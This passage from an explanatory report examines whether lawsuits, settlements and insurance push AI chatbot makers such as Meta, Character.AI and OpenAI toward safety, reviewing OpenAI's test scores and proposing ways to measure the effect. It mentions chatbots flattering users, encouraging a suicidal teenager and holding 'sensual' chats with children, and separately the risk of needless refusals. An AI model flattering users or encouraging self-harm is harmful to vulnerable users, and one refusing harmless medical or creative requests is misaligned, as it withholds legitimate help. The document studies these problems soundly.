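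Meta's August change shows that a company can act about as quickly in response to a news story as to a lawsuit. Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Hawley opened an inquiry the next day, and Meta announced new restrictions about two weeks later.

A safety change is easiest to attribute to litigation when a settlement requires it. In August 2026 Meta settled a child-safety case with a large group of states for $17 billion, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports. That settlement and a separate agreement with Texas require Meta to make many changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). But these agreements are about social media, and Meta made them with governments, not with injured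 users. The terms of Character.AI's settlements with families are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they required safer chatbots.

### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI's chief executive attributed the company's bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). People who think liability destroys young AI companies could cite this as an example.

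Character.AI's accounts suggest that its bankruptcy had causes other than liability. The company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to figures from the chief executive's court declaration relayed in Bot Mutiny's news summary, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It would have lost money even if it had paid no lawyers and no staff. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its filings that its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

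A company in this condition is hard to deter, because it is likely to fail whether or not it prevents injuries. Regulators may have more influence over a buyer. On 14 October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address the company's safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The coalition did not object to a sale but reserved the right to.

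### Did the changes improve the models?

OpenAI's published results all point to an improvement. The company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reports some of the underlying scores.

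| Test | Before the update | After the update | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide | 77% acceptable | 91% acceptable | 61% |
| Emotional dependency on the chatbot | 50% acceptable | 97% acceptable | 94% |

Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, where the Raines say GPT-4o's safeguards weakened.

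When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies in a targeted test had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. The Raines had not yet sued, so their suit cannot explain that improvement. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April had already embarrassed the company.

OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the test conversations, and a model trained to follow certain rules should do better on a test of those rules. The results are weaker evidence about whether fewer users came to harm. In the independent study of ChatGPT Health that Scott Winters cites, the crisis message often failed to appear. ChatGPT Health is a different service from the one OpenAI tested, but it came out after the October update.

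A later safeguard gives the model short summaries of worrying remarks from earlier in the conversation or from previous conversations. OpenAI found that this improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The resulting rate depends on the starting rate, since a 39% improvement could take a model from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%. The safeguard roughly addresses Vandana Joshi's allegation that ChatGPT failed to recognise a threat that had built up over many conversations.

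There is much less evidence about the downsides of these changes for users. In OpenAI's tests of the summaries, people had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the summaries and those written without them. But any damage would be unlikely to show up in ordinary chats. A better test would use requests that sound dangerous but are not, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking for help with a suicide scene.

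Some users objected to the crisis routing. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT acknowledged "strong reactions" and explained that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such complaints show that the routing annoyed people, but not how often it switched models unnecessarily.

Character.AI's ban had a more obvious downside. About 10% of the company's 20 million users, or around two million people, lost a feature, and most of them had presumably come to no harm. It would be useful to know what they did instead. If most of them spent more time with friends, the ban probably did some good, but if they moved to a chatbot that did not check ages, it may have achieved very little.

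### Insurance exclusions and new cover

Some insurers have responded to AI risks by refusing to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One version excludes only harms such as defamation, and another also excludes bodily injury and property damage. For policies that cover directors and professionals, the insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI.

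These exclusions matter most to small deployers. Suppose a health app built on another company's model gives a child the wrong dose, and the app's maker has $200,000 in the bank and an insurance policy that excludes generative AI. The family's lawyers would look for a richer defendant, probably the model's developer, as Vitek's patients did when they sued DuPont. Exclusions could therefore shift liability towards large developers even if the law stayed the same.

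Other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could cover the resulting claims. AIUC, another start-up, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard.

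Both companies examine a system before they insure it, so a careless developer may have to pay more or go without cover. In economic theory, such pricing encourages care. But no insurer appears to have published prices showing how much a developer saves by adding a particular safeguard. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from, and secret settlements reduce the number further. A policy based on average accuracy could even reward the developer of a dangerous system, because a chatbot can answer 99% of questions correctly and still encourage a suicidal teenager to act.

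The largest developers may be unable to buy enough insurance to cover their liability. The press reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the amount was much lower. If each of the 33 cases now coordinated in San Francisco ended in a $10 million award, the awards would total $330 million, and OpenAI would have to pay at least $30 million itself.

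### How someone could measure the effect

None of this evidence directly measures whether liability has made AI developers spend more on safety. The studies of manufacturers and implants measure research spending and patents in other industries, and the company announcements describe changes without giving their cost. Measuring the effect properly would require each developer's annual spending on testing and safeguards, defined the same way each year and starting before the first suits. Companies are unlikely to volunteer these figures, though courts could obtain some of them through disclosure.

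Even without the budgets, researchers could learn something about whether lawsuits make models safer by copying the design of the implant study. Families have sued over suicide and delusions, but much less over gambling or eating disorders. If lawsuits make models safer, the rate of harmful answers since 2024 should have fallen faster for suicide and delusions than for the other two subjects. Researchers could check this by putting the same questions to old and new models, as long as the old ones remain available. News coverage also concentrates on suicide, so they would need to separate the effect of publicity from that of lawsuits, perhaps by looking at subjects that attracted publicity but no lawsuits.

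From December 2026, researchers could also test the effect of the EU's new directive by sending identical questions from accounts inside and outside the EU and seeing whether the answers begin to differ. A difference would suggest that European law had changed a filter or an instruction. If the answers stayed the same, the directive might have had no effect, or the developer might have improved a single model used worldwide. Either study should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines at all would otherwise look like a success.
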